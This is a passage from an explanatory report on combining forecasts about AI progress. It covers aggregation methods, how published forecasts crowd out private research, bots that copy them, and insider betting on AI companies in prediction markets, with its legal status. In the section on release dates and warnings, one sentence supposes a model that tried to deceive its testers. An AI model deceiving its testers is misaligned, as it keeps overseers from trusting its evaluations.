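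The combined forecast also depends on where the forecasters started. If all three had started at 80%, the person who now says 60% must have found evidence against the event. If their evidence were independent, the combined forecast would be about 47%, lower than any of the reports.

### Medians, averages and weights

Planners rarely know how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, so most platforms use simpler methods, such as taking the median. The median of the three reports is 70%. It doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are, so one eccentric forecaster or one typing error barely affects it.

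A log-odds average takes the natural logarithm of each forecaster's odds, averages them, and converts the result back into a probability. For these three reports it gives 71%, almost the same as the median. The two differ more when a forecaster is very confident; for the five earlier forecasts that ranged from 30% to 95%, the log-odds average is 62% and the median is 50%. Going from 65% to 95% takes much stronger evidence than going from 35% to 65%, and a log-odds average reflects that. This improves the combined forecast if the confident forecaster knows something, but makes it worse if they are careless.

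A planner who thinks the forecasters' evidence overlaps only partly can multiply the average log-odds by a number between one (the multiplier for complete overlap) and the number of forecasters (the multiplier for no overlap). Multiplying by two in the three-person example gives 85%. Forecasters call this extremising. The planner has to estimate the right multiplier from earlier questions, and there may not be many comparable ones about AI.

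Weights can also reflect track records or how recent a forecast is. If the person who said 80% has the best record and gets twice the weight of the others, the log-odds average rises to 73%. Metaculus uses track records in its Metaculus Prediction, while its Community Prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Good Judgment Open displays the average of the most recent 40% of forecasts, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Recency matters a lot for AI because one new METR estimate can make last month's forecasts obsolete. Track records are harder to use because it can take hundreds of questions to tell a slightly better forecaster from a lucky one.

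None of these methods can make up for a lack of separate information. If all forecasts have the same typical error, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, then the average of n forecasts is as accurate as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 20 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9. Adding 980 more forecasters of the same kind raises it only to 2.0. Adding one person whose errors are unrelated to everyone else's raises it to 2.9, provided that the planner gives that person enough weight. Forecasters of AI progress who all start from METR's trend and the AI Futures Project's model may have errors at least this closely correlated.

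### A price that reveals everything

Publishing a good aggregate can remove the reason to produce it. Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) studies this problem in a market for a single risky asset. Traders can pay for information about the asset's future value or look at the price for free. When informed traders get good news, they buy, the price rises, and everyone else can guess why. But the supply of the asset also varies at random, so uninformed traders can't tell whether a high price reflects good news or scarcity. Informed traders therefore keep some of their advantage, and more people pay for research until the extra profit just covers the cost.

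Without the random variation, the price would reveal everything the informed traders knew, so nobody would pay for research. But if nobody did research, the price would contain no information, and the first person to do some could profit from it. Because neither situation can last, Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that a working market needs "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices reveal only part of what the informed traders know.

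They also calculated how much the price leaves out. When some traders are informed and others aren't, the share of the researchable information that the price fails to reveal is

(e^(2ac) − 1) ÷ n

where c is the cost of the research, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n compares the uncertainty that research can remove with the uncertainty that it can't. If n is 1 and a × c is 0.05, the price misses about 11% of the information. If the research costs twice as much, it misses 22%.

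The amount of random variation doesn't appear in this formula. In this model, more variation hides the informed traders' knowledge better, which makes research more profitable and attracts more informed traders until the price is as informative as before. Under Hanson's market scoring rule, the sponsor's subsidy, rather than random variation, makes research profitable.

Platforms that don't use money have a similar problem. If Metaculus displays a good aggregate, anyone can copy it and get a good score without learning anything about AI.

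### How a free forecast displaces research

The size of this effect depends on how people decide when to stop researching. Take a forecaster who is predicting the date on which a public model will pass 100 hours. Precision is one divided by the expected squared error, measured here in years, so a precision of 10 means a typical error of about four months. Public information has precision p. The forecaster adds private research with precision q, which costs c per unit, and tries to minimise

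1 ÷ (p + q) + c × q

The first term is the expected squared error and the second is the cost of the research. The forecaster stops when one more unit would reduce the error by exactly what it costs:

1 ÷ (p + q)² = c, so p + q = 1 ÷ √c

If c is 0.01, the forecaster wants a total precision of 10, wherever it comes from. With no public information, q is 10. If a free forecast with precision 4 appears, q falls to 6, so the forecaster does less work and is as accurate as before.

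However, the combined forecast gets worse. If 20 forecasters do separate research, they produce 200 units of new information without the free forecast and 120 with it. Adding the 4 public units, which everyone shares, brings the combined precision to 124 in the second case. The combined forecast's typical error rises from 26 days to 33.

A mediocre public forecast can lower the combined precision more than a poor one. If the public forecast's precision, p, is 10, nobody does any research, and the combined precision is 10 instead of 200. Raising p above 10 helps, but p would have to reach 200 to match what the 20 forecasters would have produced without a public forecast.

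The example assumes that each unit of research costs the same, but a forecaster usually learns less in the tenth hour of reading than in the first. In *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information*, Ui (2022) explains that crowding out is greatest when the cost per unit is constant. If the total cost instead rises with the square of q, and is set so that forecasters still choose 10 when there is no public forecast, a public forecast with precision 4 reduces q only to about 7.5, and the 20 forecasters together produce about 151 units of new information.

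Crowding out is stronger when forecasters also want to agree with one another. Suppose each is graded on how close her forecast is to the midpoint between the truth and the average forecast. Public information is then more useful to her because it also helps her predict the others' forecasts. With a constant cost per unit, Ui's formula implies that q falls from 10 to 2, so the group produces only 40 units of new information. The effect is weaker if forecasters instead want to stand out. If each aims as far beyond the truth as in the exaggeration examples, with a target of 1.5 times the truth minus half the average forecast, q falls only to 7.3.

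In *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2022), people choose what to learn as well as how much. Each unit of public information again displaces one unit of private research when people don't care what others do. It displaces more than one when they want to match others, so each person ends up knowing less in total than they would without it. This is another drawback of paying forecasters for agreement, as reciprocal scoring does.

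### When publication is still worthwhile

A free forecast also reduces the cost of research. In the first example, it lowers each forecaster's research cost from 0.10 to 0.06, saving the 20 forecasters 0.8 in total. Their individual accuracy doesn't change, but the combined forecast's expected squared error rises from 0.0050 to 0.0081. If such errors harm each user of the combined forecast as much as they harm a forecaster, the savings outweigh the lost accuracy with fewer than about 260 users. With 1,000 users, it would be better to withhold the free forecast until the forecasters had done their own research.

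Colombo, Femminis and Pavan (2014), in *Information Acquisition and Welfare*, showed that people may use information efficiently and still gather the wrong amount of it. Because public information crowds out private research, it is less valuable to society when people gather too little and more valuable when they gather too much. Ten investment funds that each build the same private model of AI progress are probably spending too much, and a good public model could save most of that money. Panelists who earn a flat fee probably do too little research, and showing them an existing forecast first would lead them to do even less.

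Economists disagree about how to respond when markets attract the wrong amount of research. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) describe proposals that range from subsidising research, because everyone can learn from it, to taxing transactions, because much research only helps one trader beat another.

Ui examined what a public body should publish to avoid the worst outcome when it does not know how much research costs the people who use its information. Full publication is the safest choice when society benefits from people's decisions moving together. Society would benefit in this way from examination boards all redesigning their projects if a capable model is coming. It might not benefit when investors act together, because they could cause a crash by all selling at once. In the model where people choose what to learn, publishing nothing is never best, because people who start with almost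 no information spend too much on research.

*Crowding In* (2024) challenges the crowding-out argument. It describes a market in which some public information increases traders' demand for private information, but too much reduces it. According to its introduction, empirical studies generally don't support the view that public information always discourages private research.

METR's published time horizons led the AI Futures Project to build a forecasting model and ErnestScribbler to reanalyse the data. Neither would have run METR's tests themselves, so publishing the results didn't displace any work. Publishing a probability for the 100-hour question is more likely to displace work, because forecasters would otherwise have tried to estimate it themselves. A sponsor can therefore publish measurements freely and be more careful about when to publish the aggregate forecast.

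### Who reveals first and who waits

A market also needs traders to reveal their information while it is still useful. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, found that the timing depends on whether each trader's information adds less or more to the forecast once the others' information is known.

Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less once you have the other. A barometer reading is worth less to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella if they have already seen a cloudy sky. Two pieces of information are complements if each is worth more once you have the other. Temperature and dew point are complements because neither predicts rain well alone, but rain is likely when the two are close together. Chen and Waggoner proved that traders under Hanson's rule rush to reveal substitutes and hold back complements for as long as they can.

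The 100-hour question could involve complements. Imagine that one trader knows whether a company will release its next model by June, and another knows whether that model can reach 100 hours. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and both must be yes for the event to happen, so the opening price is 25 cents. With b at $10,000:

- The first trader to reveal what they know makes about $2,160 on average.
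- The second trader makes about $3,470 on average.

Each trader would rather trade second, so the price may stay at 25 cents until shortly before the deadline. If both traders knew the same fact, the second to trade would make nothing, so both would rush to trade first.

Later reports can also be worth more than earlier ones even when everyone has the same kind of information. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a 2% chance and each trader has a tip that is right 80% of the time. One tip hardly changes anyone's mind about such an unlikely event, but several that agree can. If a sponsor pays $10,000 times the improvement in the paper's version of the Brier score, the first report earns about $17 on average, the second $41 and the third $62. After that, the rewards fall. Many important questions about AI concern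 unlikely events, so early warnings may be poorly paid.

Rushing can also waste money. In another example from Schoenebeck and colleagues, an answer is worth $10,000, every $1,000 of research buys a 30% chance of finding it, and only the first trader to find it gets paid. A sponsor could hire one person for $3,333 and be certain of the answer. Ten traders competing for a $10,000 prize would together spend about $9,700 for a 97% chance of finding it, which uses up everything the answer is worth.

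Schoenebeck and colleagues propose two designs to avoid these problems. If the sponsor needs an answer by a certain date, traders can report in a single batch, so nobody gains by reporting earlier or waiting for others. If the answer loses value gradually, the sponsor can pay each trader according to how much the report was worth when it arrived. An examination board that has to decide by February could use the first design and close the batch in January.

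### When a government will respond

A forecast can lead to a policy that changes the outcome. If forecasters expect bookkeeping jobs to halve, a government might pay firms to keep their staff, and the jobs might not disappear. Someone who expects the jobs to halve also has less reason to study bookkeeping.

*Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention* (Nieto-Barthaburu, 2026) models forecasters who expect a policymaker to respond to events. The policymaker uses her own information and ignores the forecasts, but the forecasters must still predict the outcome after she acts. In a simplified version, she knows exactly what is coming and offsets half of it. A forecaster's error about the underlying trend then causes only half as much error in the forecast, and the best total precision falls from 10 to 5. Public information already provides 4, so each forecaster does 1 unit of research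 instead of 6. If the policymaker offsets 60% or more, they do none.

Some policies have the opposite effect. A government that reacts to rapid AI progress by subsidising data centres may speed it up further. If policy increases the underlying trend's effect by half, the best total precision rises to 15, and each forecaster does 11 units of research.

When a policymaker is trying to prevent an outcome, Nieto-Barthaburu finds that better public information could either increase or reduce a forecaster's research. It replaces some of that research, as it usually does. But it also leads the policymaker to rely less on her own private information, so she offsets less of the outcome and leaves the forecaster more to predict.

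There is some evidence that forecasters do little private research in these conditions. Nieto-Barthaburu cites a 2010 study by Andrew Patton and Allan Timmermann, who found that professional forecasts of American growth and inflation made shortly before the outcome differ very little. They concluded that the forecasters were using the same public data. This fits the model, because central banks try to keep inflation near a target. But a lot of public data is also available by then, which could explain the agreement without any policy response.

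A sponsor can reduce the problem by asking for conditional forecasts, such as how many bookkeepers will have jobs in 2031 if the government introduces no new support. These give forecasters a reason to study the underlying trend and are more useful to the officials choosing the policy. The 100-hour question is less vulnerable because few policies, other than one that delayed a model's release, could change the answer by June.

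### What happened when a website hid the crowd's forecast

The best evidence on hiding forecasts comes from Estimize, a website where professionals, students and other volunteers predict companies' quarterly earnings. Users could originally see one another's forecasts and the site's average before entering their own. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, used the site's records to identify users who had looked at these first. Those users gave less weight to their own information. Their individual forecasts were more accurate, but the average of the group's forecasts was less accurate.

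Users who know little may be more likely to look at other people's forecasts, so Da and Huang also ran an experiment in 2015. They hid the other Estimize forecasts from randomly chosen users, who could still see the average forecast from Wall Street analysts. They then matched each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by a user who could see both. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the matched forecasts for 62 of 103 earnings announcements. If hiding the forecasts made no difference, a result at least this good would happen about once in 40 experiments.

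In a pilot with 13 companies, each user made a blind forecast and could revise it as soon as they saw the others' forecasts. The average of the blind forecasts significantly beat the average of the revised ones for ten companies, lost for two and tied for one. However, most of the differences were tiny. For Apple, the two averages were off by 7.44 and 7.45 cents per share. The total error across all 13 companies was almost the same for both methods, because the blind average did much worse on Gilead. The pilot is therefore evidence that hiding forecasts usually helps, but it is weaker evidence that the benefit is large.

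Estimize found the results convincing and began hiding forecasts from everyone in November 2015. Over the following year, its average beat Wall Street's 64% of the time, compared with 57% before the experiment. Other changes may have contributed, although Da and Huang checked that the improvement wasn't simply due to more people taking part. The improvement was largest for companies with ten or fewer forecasts, from 55% to 64%. For companies with more than 30, the rise from 62% to 67% could have been luck. Many AI questions, including many in Metaculus's tournament on AI and jobs, attract few enough forecasters for hiding forecasts to matter.

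Da and Huang also found that people copied most when they had seen forecasts from influential users, meaning those whose pages others often visited. These users were no more accurate than anyone else. When they were too optimistic early on, later forecasters tended to repeat the mistake instead of cancelling it out. A well-known AI forecaster who publishes a date before a panel has voted could have a similar effect on the panel.

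Other experiments are less consistent. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) describes a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and others in which people answered general knowledge questions. Seeing other people's estimates made the group less accurate and its members more confident. But *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* notes that some researchers expect seeing other people's answers to improve accuracy, because it can prevent wild guesses. Estimize's blind users could still see Wall Street's average, which probably prevented most wild guesses. Similarly, people asked how many bookkeepers will have jobs in 2031 would do better if the sponsor showed them the current number.

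Laboratory markets also give some reason to doubt the theory that good prices discourage research. Galanis and Mikhalishchev cite several experiments in which traders bought more information than they should have, and prices still failed to reflect all of it. People may therefore do some research even when copying the price would pay better. But students who can buy a clue with one click in a laboratory may behave differently from people who have to spend weeks studying AI.

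Metaculus hides its aggregate forecast for a while after a question opens. This encourages forecasters to think for themselves, but readers may have to wait weeks to see the aggregate. Forecasters can also start copying it as soon as it appears.

### AI systems that read published forecasts

AI systems make copying much easier. A bot that searches the web for the 100-hour question will probably find METR's trend, the AI Futures Project's dates and any forecasts on Manifold or Metaculus. If it combines them well, its forecast may be very accurate. But if Metaculus then adds that forecast to its aggregate, the aggregate will count the same evidence twice.

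Copying can even stop an aggregate from changing. Suppose 20 people and 30 bots all forecast 50% on the 100-hour question, and the bots repeat the published median every day. METR then publishes a surprisingly high estimate, and all 20 people move to 70%. The median stays at 50% because 30 of the 50 forecasts are still 50%. The bots copy it again the next day, so it never moves. Giving more weight to recent forecasts makes this worse if the bots update more often than the people do.

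An ordinary average would eventually correct itself, rising to 58% on the first day, 63% on the second, and close to 70% within about a week. A method that treats the forecasts as independent evidence would instead overshoot. If three bots copied one person's forecast of 70%, it would produce a combined probability of 93%.

Real bots do more than repeat a median, and the best are nearly as accurate as professional forecasters. But Dominus found that no forecaster on ForecastBench clearly beat the market price it was given, which suggests that it is hard to add information to a good public forecast. A bot can be accurate and still contribute nothing new, so a sponsor can't tell from its Brier score alone whether to include it in an aggregate.

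A direct test is to compare the aggregate's score with and without the bot over many questions. A sponsor could also run each bot twice, once with access to published forecasts and once without. A bot whose accuracy falls sharply without them was mostly copying. The sponsor could use the version without access in the aggregate, even though it is less accurate alone, for the same reason that Estimize uses blind forecasts. Keeping published forecasts from a bot is difficult in practice, because news articles and blog posts quote market prices, and the bot may have seen older forecasts in training.

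AI could also reduce crowding out by making research cheaper. In the earlier example, if the cost per unit falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, each forecaster wants a total precision of 100. A public forecast with precision 4 then reduces each forecaster's private research only from 100 to 96. Twenty forecasters doing separate research would together produce 1,920 units of new information. But if they all use similar AI systems that read the same documents, they may all produce the same 96 units.

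The most useful bots for an aggregate would therefore be those that find evidence other forecasters don't have. For example, a bot might rerun a test on a newly released model or read job advertisements in a language few forecasters know. A sponsor who wants variety could pay for these tasks directly and give each bot different sources.

### Choosing what to publish and when

Publishing an aggregate immediately is best for users who have to act soon. It is also the only option in an ordinary prediction market, because traders need to see the price. Markets suit questions where evidence arrives constantly and old forecasts quickly become useless. On slower questions, people have more time to copy the aggregate and less new evidence to correct them.

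Delaying publication helps keep forecasters' research independent, but a forecast published after a decision can't inform it. For the 100-hour question, a sponsor could collect sealed forecasts until mid-January, publish the aggregate with the forecasters' reasons, and run another sealed round in April. The examination boards would get the first forecast in time to redesign their projects, and the second round could use METR's latest estimates. The April forecasts would be less independent because the forecasters would already have seen the January result.

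The sponsor could also ask everyone for two forecasts, one before seeing the others and one after, which takes little more effort than asking once. In Da and Huang's pilot, seeing the crowd's answer reduced the average individual error for ten of the 13 companies but usually made the combined forecast slightly worse. A reader who wants to follow one expert should therefore use the revised forecast, while a planner who wants a combined number should usually use the first ones. Revised forecasts should still get more weight if people shared evidence between the two rounds, instead of only seeing one another's numbers.

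Another compromise is to publish only some of the information. A sponsor can show forecasters METR's measurements and the current employment figures while hiding the group's forecast. It can also publish a rough range, such as 30% to 50%, which would help some users but give forecasters less to copy. That range wouldn't help the examination board, whose decision depends on whether the probability is above or below 40%.

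A sponsor can publish the aggregate and stop paying people to copy it. Good Judgment Open ranks forecasters by how much better their Brier scores are than the crowd's median score, so someone who always agrees with the crowd gets about zero. A sponsor could do the same with money by paying each forecaster M times the difference between the aggregate's Brier score and their own.

This also removes much of the waste in the $125,000 Brier rule, which mostly paid people for saying 50%. With the same M and a published aggregate of 50%, someone who says 50% gets nothing. A forecaster whose research leads her to 70% gets $20,000 if the event happens and owes $30,000 if it doesn't, so she expects to make $5,000 on average.

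Few volunteers would agree to owe $30,000. Cancelling their losses would bring back the incentive to gamble, because someone with no information could report 100% and get $31,250 half the time. A sponsor can avoid the debt by awarding points instead of money, and can use the points to choose whom to hire at a fixed fee for the next round of research.

The payment has to depend on the forecaster's own score, not on how much she improves the group's average. Suppose five others say 50% and she believes 70%. If she reports 70%, the average rises only to 53%. If she reports 100%, it rises to 58%, which is as close to 70% as she can bring it. Paying for her effect on the average would therefore reward her for exaggerating. She would earn nothing if the payment depended on her effect on the median, since the median of the six forecasts would still be 50%.

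## Handling what AI companies know and the public does not

Combining forecasts cannot add a fact that none of the forecasters knows. Only insiders, people whose jobs give them relevant information that the public lacks, know some of the most important facts about the 100-hour question. A researcher at an AI company may have seen an unreleased model's test results or know that a training run has gone badly, and a product manager may know the planned release date. Outsiders have to guess these things from METR's trend and the models already on sale.

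The resulting forecasts can differ widely. On METR's trend, the time horizon of public models rises from 27 hours on 20 November 2026 to 100 hours in mid-June 2027. Suppose one company already had an unreleased model with a 60-hour horizon on 20 November. With the same doubling time of 3.6 months, the company would have a 100-hour model after log₂(100 ÷ 60) × 3.6 ≈ 2.7 months, in early February, and more than four months left to release it. An employee who knew this could reasonably forecast 85% while outsiders stayed near 50%.

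### How insiders drive other traders away

In 1985, the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom modeled what happens when insiders trade. In their model, a market maker always offers to buy and to sell, but can't tell which traders are insiders.

Suppose contracts on the 100-hour question start at 50 cents. One trader in ten is an insider who knows the answer, and the rest buy or sell at random. When someone buys, the chance that the answer is yes rises to 55%, so the market maker has to charge 55 cents to avoid losing money on average. For the same reason, the market maker pays only 45 cents to someone who sells. An insider makes 45 cents per contract, and each of the other traders loses 5 cents on average. There are nine of them for each insider, so the market maker breaks even.

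The table shows what this does to an outside researcher who has spent $5,000 and now believes the chance is 70%.

| Share of insiders | Price to buy | Price to sell | Researcher's expected profit per contract | Contracts needed to repay $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 cents | 50 cents | 20 cents | 25,000 |
| 10% | 55 cents | 45 cents | 15 cents | 33,333 |
| 30% | 65 cents | 35 cents | 5 cents | 100,000 |
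| 40% | 70 cents | 30 cents | 0 | Impossible |

Insiders make the price more accurate. If the answer is yes, the price typically reaches about 60 cents after 20 trades with 10% insiders, and about 98 cents with 30%. But insiders also widen the spread, which gives the other traders a reason to leave. If there are 10 insiders among 100 traders and 60 of the others leave, insiders make up a quarter of the remaining traders and the spread grows from 10 cents to 25. If only insiders are left, the market maker has to charge $1 for a contract and pay nothing to buy one, so trading stops.

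The automated trader in Hanson's market scoring rule never widens its spread, so the sponsor pays the insiders instead. With b at $10,000, an insider who is certain of the answer can take almost all of the $6,931 that the sponsor risks. Outside researchers also need a larger subsidy when insiders may trade first. If our researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that an insider will trade before she does, her expected profit halves. The sponsor has to double b to keep her working, which raises its maximum loss from about $42,100 to $84,200.

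### Suspicious bets on AI companies

In February 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had fired an employee over prediction market trading. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report. OpenAI executive Fidji Simo told staff that the employee had used confidential company information in connection with outside prediction markets, including Polymarket. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell which prices the employee affected or how much money was involved.

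The same report describes a much larger set of suspicious bets. Polymarket's ledger is public, but it lists digital wallets instead of names. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, searched the ledger for bets on OpenAI since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, based on signs such as new accounts, little trading history and unusually large stakes. The bets concerned the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, and whether Sam Altman would keep his job. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, bets from 13 new wallets on the correct outcome totaled $309,486.

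The technology news site The Information reported a smaller case from December 2025, in which a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made a combined profit of more than $13,000.

Nobody has publicly shown that any of these wallets belonged to an insider. One person can own several wallets, and a product launch attracts new customers who have read the same rumours. To judge how unusual the 13 wallets were, one would also need to know how many new wallets bet on the wrong outcome during those 40 hours. The timing is still suspicious, and OpenAI dismissed an employee who, according to its own investigation, had traded on confidential information.

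Prosecutors have described one case of alleged insider betting at an AI company, although the bets were about web searches. In May 2026 they charged Michele Spagnuolo, a security engineer at Google, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that he used internal data to make $1.2 million on Polymarket by betting on Google's list of the most-searched people of 2025 (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information*, 2026). One bet was on the singer D4vd, whom traders had given almost no chance of coming first. Google said he had found the material with a tool available to all its employees. If information about an AI model were as easy to find inside a company, thousands of people could trade on it.

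### How much of the price comes from insiders

Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied Polymarket's complete trading history from 2023 to 2025, covering 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trades. For each account, they generated 10,000 random versions of its trading history, keeping the events, times and amounts the same but randomizing whether each trade was a buy or a sell. They classified a trader as skilled if the real profits beat nearly all of the random versions. Only 3.14% of accounts passed, but Nechepurenko (2026) reports in *Information Leakage at Population Scale* that these traders accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer.

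These skilled accounts are not necessarily insiders. Nechepurenko's *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) points out that the test can't distinguish someone who is good at basketball bets from someone who trades on military secrets. The test also includes only accounts that traded on at least ten events, so it excludes an employee who opens an account, makes one large bet and disappears. Gómez-Cram and colleagues looked for such accounts separately and flagged 1,950, about 0.1% of the total, but nobody knows how many of them belonged to insiders.

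The skill is at least fairly persistent. Of the accounts that passed the test on one set of events, 44% also passed on another, compared with about 10% in similar tests of mutual fund managers. For a sponsor, this suggests that a small group of repeat winners provides most of the useful information, and that forecasts would suffer if insiders took the profits that keep this group trading.

Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir used a different method and estimated that suspicious trades on Polymarket had made about $143 million. They scored each combination of wallet and market on features such as the size, timing and profitability of the bets. Because profit is one of the features, some lucky bets will look suspicious.

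One could instead measure how much of a price's total movement came before the news. If a contract opens at 20 cents, trades at 60 cents just before the announcement and then pays $1, half of the movement came early. Nechepurenko tried to calculate a version of this measure for 12,708 Polymarket markets on military action, regulation and company announcements, but could score only 88. The result stayed about the same for only 12 of those when the assumed time of the news changed slightly. Questions often used vague words such as "strike", which made it hard to tell when the event had happened. Early movement can also come from good public analysis. There is therefore no reliable estimate of how much insiders have improved prices on AI questions.

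### What American law prohibits

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and swaps in the United States. Swaps include contracts whose payments depend on an event with potential economic consequences. In a March notice in the Federal Register (2026), the CFTC wrote that prediction market contracts may be swaps or futures, and that an exchange offering either to the general public must register with the agency.

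The main restriction on insiders is the CFTC's anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1. Trading is generally unlawful under the rule if the trader obtained or used confidential information deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. As *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains, the rule doesn't prohibit people from trading just because they know something the public doesn't.

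An outsider who spends $5,000 testing public models can therefore trade on the results. An employee who has promised to keep a release date secret and then bets on it probably breaks the rule. A company that trades on its own test results might not break it, because the company owns the information. It could still break an exchange's rules or the law against manipulation.

The nearest thing to a precedent is a military case. In April 2026 prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, a special forces soldier who they say helped plan the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with crimes including commodities fraud and wire fraud. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* alleges that he made more than $400,000 on Polymarket by using classified information about the timing of the raid. The CFTC also sued him, in its first insider trading case over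 event contracts, according to Investment Executive's *CFTC alleges insider trading on prediction market*.

Part of the CFTC's case relies on the "Eddie Murphy rule", a 2010 provision on the misuse of government information that the agency had never used before. The rule could apply to an American official who tests an unreleased model, but not to an ordinary employee of an AI company. The reasoning in the rest of the case would apply to such an employee more easily. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Charge Army Soldier for Prediction Markets Insider Trading* explains that Van Dyke allegedly took information that belonged to the government and used it in breach of a duty of trust. An employee who secretly traded on their company's release date would be misusing the employer's information in much the same way.

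No court has yet convicted anyone on this theory in a prediction market case. Van Dyke pleaded not guilty, and in early December he was still contesting the plan to try him in New York (ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*, 2026). Tupikova reported in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (2026) that his trial there was about to begin and that the question of whether the contracts were swaps remained open. Prosecutors call the contracts "inherently economic" and argue that they meet even the test used by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court (Tupikova's *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*, 2026).

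Spagnuolo's lawyers dispute the same point in their request to dismiss the charges, which is described in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). They argue that the law was never meant to cover bets on the most-searched person, that the United States has no authority over an Italian who was living in Zurich and betting on a foreign platform, and that the data had no commercial value to Google. A contract on the release of a major AI model has much clearer economic consequences, and the model's release date is valuable to competitors. The argument about foreign platforms could help an AI company's overseas staff as much as Spagnuolo.

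New rules should make insiders easier to identify on American exchanges. On 23 November 2026 the CFTC announced a final rule on data reporting for event contracts on which traders put up the full amount they could lose, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026). Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) reports that exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027. An investigator could then check the names of people who bet on a release against the company's list of employees. The rule will probably help less with Polymarket's main platform, which is officially run by a company based in Panama and is off limits to Americans.

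### What companies and platforms prohibit

OpenAI's policy bans staff from using confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. Google called Spagnuolo's alleged bets a serious breach of its policies and put him on leave. The Information reported that more companies were extending their rules on share trading to cover prediction markets. Morrison Foerster advises companies to write such policies and train their staff.

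Platforms used to be more welcoming to insiders. In 2025, Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, called it "cool" that his site gave people a financial incentive to divulge information, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) reported that Polymarket published stricter rules in March 2026 and said it had itself alerted the authorities to the soldier. Kalshi bans insider trading and has disciplined users for it, including three political candidates who bet on their own campaigns, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

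These policies deter people with good jobs to lose. An engineer earning several hundred thousand dollars a year would be foolish to risk dismissal for a share of $13,000. The policies do less to deter a contractor whose work ends next month or a friend who hears about a release over dinner.

### Whether to let insiders trade anyway

The legal scholar Henry Manne argued in 1966 that insider trading in shares should be legal, partly because it moves prices towards the shares' true value. His argument is somewhat persuasive for AI. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* suggests that markets could keep the public and policymakers aware of what happens inside AI companies, and that sponsors might subsidise the most important markets.

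Insiders' information is also cheaper to get. Under Hanson's rule, a sponsor has to risk $42,100 to pay for an outsider's research. An insider may already know the answer, so a $6,931 subsidy could be enough to get them to reveal it. And if a company is hiding something the public ought to know, the loss of secrecy is a benefit.

However, the information often seems to come out too late to be useful. The suspicious bets on OpenAI's browser came within 40 hours of its launch, and those on GPT-5.2 within about a week of its release. Insiders have good reasons to wait, because plans change and an early bet ties up their money. Bets this late don't help the examination board, but the traders on the other side still lose money to them.

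If any employee could profit by betting on a release date, managers would tell fewer people the date, and might not tell the staff responsible for safety. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* acknowledges that people may change their behaviour to prevent leaks, and that some leaked information could be dangerous. It also says that AI companies and their staff could become even richer at other traders' expense.

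The case for tolerating bets by insiders is strongest when it matters to know the answer months ahead and outsiders can't research the question. The known and suspected cases are very different, so sponsors would probably do better to support the bans and get the information in other ways. A company could still let its staff bet on subjects they know well but have no secret information about, such as employment in 2031. Such bets would be hard to call deceptive if the employer had openly agreed to them.

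### Release dates pay better than warnings

A market rewards insiders for moving the price, which makes some secrets worth far more than others. Take two employees who can trade under Hanson's rule with b at $10,000:

- One knows for certain that a model will come out this month, when the market gives it 50%. She can make almost $6,931.
- The other has seen test results that raise the chance of an AI-caused disaster within five years from 1% to 2%. Her expected profit is 10,000 × (0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98 ÷ 0.99)) ≈ $39.

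A government would care much more about the second employee's information, because it doubles the estimated risk of a disaster. She would also have to wait up to five years for her $39, and she would most likely lose money.

Many risks have no market to trade in. Someone who knows that a model tried to deceive its testers can't easily bet on it, because no public source would settle the question unless the company published the result. Regulation may also limit contracts on these risks. American law lets the CFTC block contracts on activities such as terrorism, assassination and war when they are against the public interest. *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that the agency approved a new rule on these contracts on 4 December 2026.

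Insiders can also profit by causing the event they have bet on. Levin and colleagues treat this as a separate risk from misusing information, because a trader may be able to influence the outcome without knowing any secrets. Suppose an engineer who approves releases buys 20,000 contracts against the 100-hour question at 50 cents each. If she delays the model's release from 28 June to 2 July and no other model qualifies, she makes a profit of $10,000.

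A few days' delay does little harm. It would be much worse if she had bet on a release by June and approved the model without finishing its safety tests. A ban on betting on one's own employer is therefore worth having even if insider trading makes prices more accurate.

### What companies publish voluntarily

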